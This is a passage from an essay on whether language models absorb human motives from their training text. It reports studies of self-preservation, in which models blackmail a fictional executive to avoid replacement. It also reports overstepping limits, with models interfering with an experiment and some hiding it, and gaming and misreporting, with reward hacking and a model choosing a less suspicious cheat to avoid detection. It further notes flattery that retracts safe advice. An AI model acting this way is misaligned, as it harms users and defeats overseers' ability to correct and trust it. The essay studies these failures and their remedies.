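Instrumental convergence explains the middle column well, since a deleted model can't serve American interests, but it explains the high rates on the right less easily. Bostrom had said that a program might accept destruction if a copy elsewhere would go on pursuing its goal, and here an improved successor was about to do that. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved roughly as he would have predicted, but Claude Opus 4 did not. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, as a frightened employee might. Others wrote that the successor might not have the same priorities, or that they didn't trust Kyle because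 of his affair.

The story was artificial, but the models weren't simply playing along with an obvious test. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real, it committed blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it called it a test.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. They concluded that because Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, a model in charge of an email account had fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories, probably from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

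If they are right, the motive came from people's fears about machines rather than from their own wish to live. In an odder example, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and let the model finish. It wrote "making paperclips". Nothing in Claude's training would have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the model had presumably picked up the idea from Bostrom's cautionary tale about a paperclip-making AI, or from one of the many later versions, and answered as if it were that AI.

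Part of the remedy was more fiction. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, mixed with stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A more direct method, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked equally well. Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model trained with these methods, had a misbehaviour rate of zero on the tests.

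This is the best evidence yet for Brin's and Goertzel's idea of bringing up an AI, because giving reasons changed behaviour in situations that the lessons hadn't covered. It also makes Hinton's wish to keep serial killers' diaries out of training data seem sensible. But a score of zero on a known test doesn't prove that a model has good character. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations much like the blackmail test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone either, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

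In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in more recent models. In one simulation, an AI research assistant objected to an experiment that it thought would take away another model's ability to withdraw consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid interference in their 200 runs, but many interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.7 in two.

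The models' defense of another mind looks like the sympathy that optimists had hoped for, but that mind was another AI, and the models overrode the people in charge to protect it. Sutskever's plan for an AI that cares about all sentient life would have to address this. The rates don't measure how often it would happen in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues had searched for situations that produced failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro also said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

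### What the rewards add

An AI assistant's flattery probably has two sources. One is the training text, which includes courtiers and salesmen flattering people. Marks and colleagues cite work showing that when researchers strengthen the features that respond to human flattery, the assistant flatters too. The other is post-training, which encourages flattery because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it praised users for almost anything, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings.

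*Story Imprinting* also found a form of flattery by accident. When a user insulted an ordinary copy of Kimi K2.6, the model sometimes took back the safe advice it had just given, apparently to placate the user. The new advice could hurt someone who follows it, even though the model bears no grudge. This counts against the argument that a machine that wants our approval will behave well. Developers can reduce the habit, though, and Anthropic found it "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6.

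*Reward hacking*, or gaming a test, comes more from the training itself. A model that earns reward when its program passes a set of checks may learn to pass them without fixing the program. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, states that cheating on tasks increased more during post-training than any other kind of misbehaviour the company measured. Anthropic traced at least some of this misbehaviour to particular training data that had encouraged it. In one case, the model had a nearly perfect answer that was obviously a cheat, but it submitted a less suspicious one after reasoning about how to avoid detection.

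*Creating Friendly AI* had warned that AIs bred for chess would end up wanting to win at chess. Kutasov and colleagues say that their stories and explanations wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to game real coding tasks deceived people and undermined oversight more, though they didn't become broadly malicious.

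Human patterns show up even here. Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos Preview to prove an inequality that had no proof, and a signal in the network that they associate with desperation was part of the lead-up to its cheating. A student facing an impossible exam might also cheat out of desperation. The model's reason to cheat came from reward, but pretraining may have added something that works like panic.

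Anthropic found that some of its 2026 models had pursued assigned tasks recklessly, and that newer ones did so less often but still at worrying rates. It also found that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low".

### The actress and the drunks

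Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that none of this makes a model's motives human. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She may become very good at acting drunk, but she won't become drunk, and her predictions would get worse if she did. People can predict an angry friend by feeling a little of the anger themselves, because both have the same kind of brain. A network starts out nothing like a human, so it has no such shortcut. This also undercuts Sutskever's hope for empathy, which relied on a mind modelling others with the circuit it uses for itself.

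The story is a good reply to the claim that a model which writes angry sentences must be angry. It helps less in working out what a model wants, because the actress had her own life and wishes before she walked into the bar, and it is unclear whether the network has anything comparable. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is an alien agent with its own purposes that wears the assistant as a mask. At the other, it is more like an operating system that runs the assistant and wants nothing itself.

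They have evidence on both sides. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as though the request were part of a computer file, as a pretrained model might. It showed no sign of an agent pursuing goals of its own. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences as an assistant affected its predictions even when it was continuing a user's message. The user was tossing a coin to decide between a harmless probability problem, on heads, and a plan to poison a city's water, on tails. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%, while the pretrained version was close to even across many such choices.

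In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence, because developers train for it. Similarly, they say, our ancestors reliably passed on their genes until people invented birth control. They argue that you have to watch a mind in strange situations and under pressure to learn what it wants, and that models look inhuman in those conditions. Models do make mistakes no person would make, but the blackmail tests were both strange and stressful, and the models' behaviour in them was recognisably human.

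The comparison with birth control also omits a difference between evolution and AI training. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't make them care about it directly. A pretrained network has a detailed concept of kindness before post-training begins, and developers can aim at it. They are therefore better placed than the lottery player in Yudkowsky's 2008 comparison, although they can't yet check whether the network has learned kindness or something that only looks like it in training. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that the worry about alien drives is serious. But he is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help make stronger ones safe.

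Yudkowsky and Soares also imagined a company training an AI on nothing but humanity's kind words. They thought the result might move them to tears, but "It wouldn't be real." For the people living with such a machine, whether the kindness was real would matter less than whether it governed everything the machine did. An AI that always behaved like a kind character would be as safe as that character. Kutasov and colleagues have shown that developers can improve the character an AI plays, but their tests can't establish that an AI will never depart from it.

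The two sides also disagree about resentment. Marks and colleagues advise developers to treat the assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, because the network may otherwise portray it as a mistreated worker who sabotages the boss. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, reject the idea that overworked AIs would turn on humanity in revenge, though it would support their conclusion. Yudkowsky said much the same in 2001, when it was more likely to be true. Today's models can act as if they hold a grudge after reading a hundred short stories about one, and any sabotage would do the same damage whether or not the model felt anything.

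These findings are weak evidence about a superintelligence. Programs have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing a human game, so training by reward can produce skilled pursuit of a goal without a human character. If companies keep expanding that kind of training, human writing may shape less of a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues didn't notice this happening in 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they think it could. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an essay by someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism, explains that the pessimists' extra worry doesn't come from today's language models, so polite chatbots do little to reassure them.

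Human writing also has the gap that weakened the case for emulation, since nearly all the kind people it describes lived among others who could stop them. A network continuing a story about a kind character who has become stronger than everyone else combined has few examples to draw on besides novels, scripture and accounts of kings.
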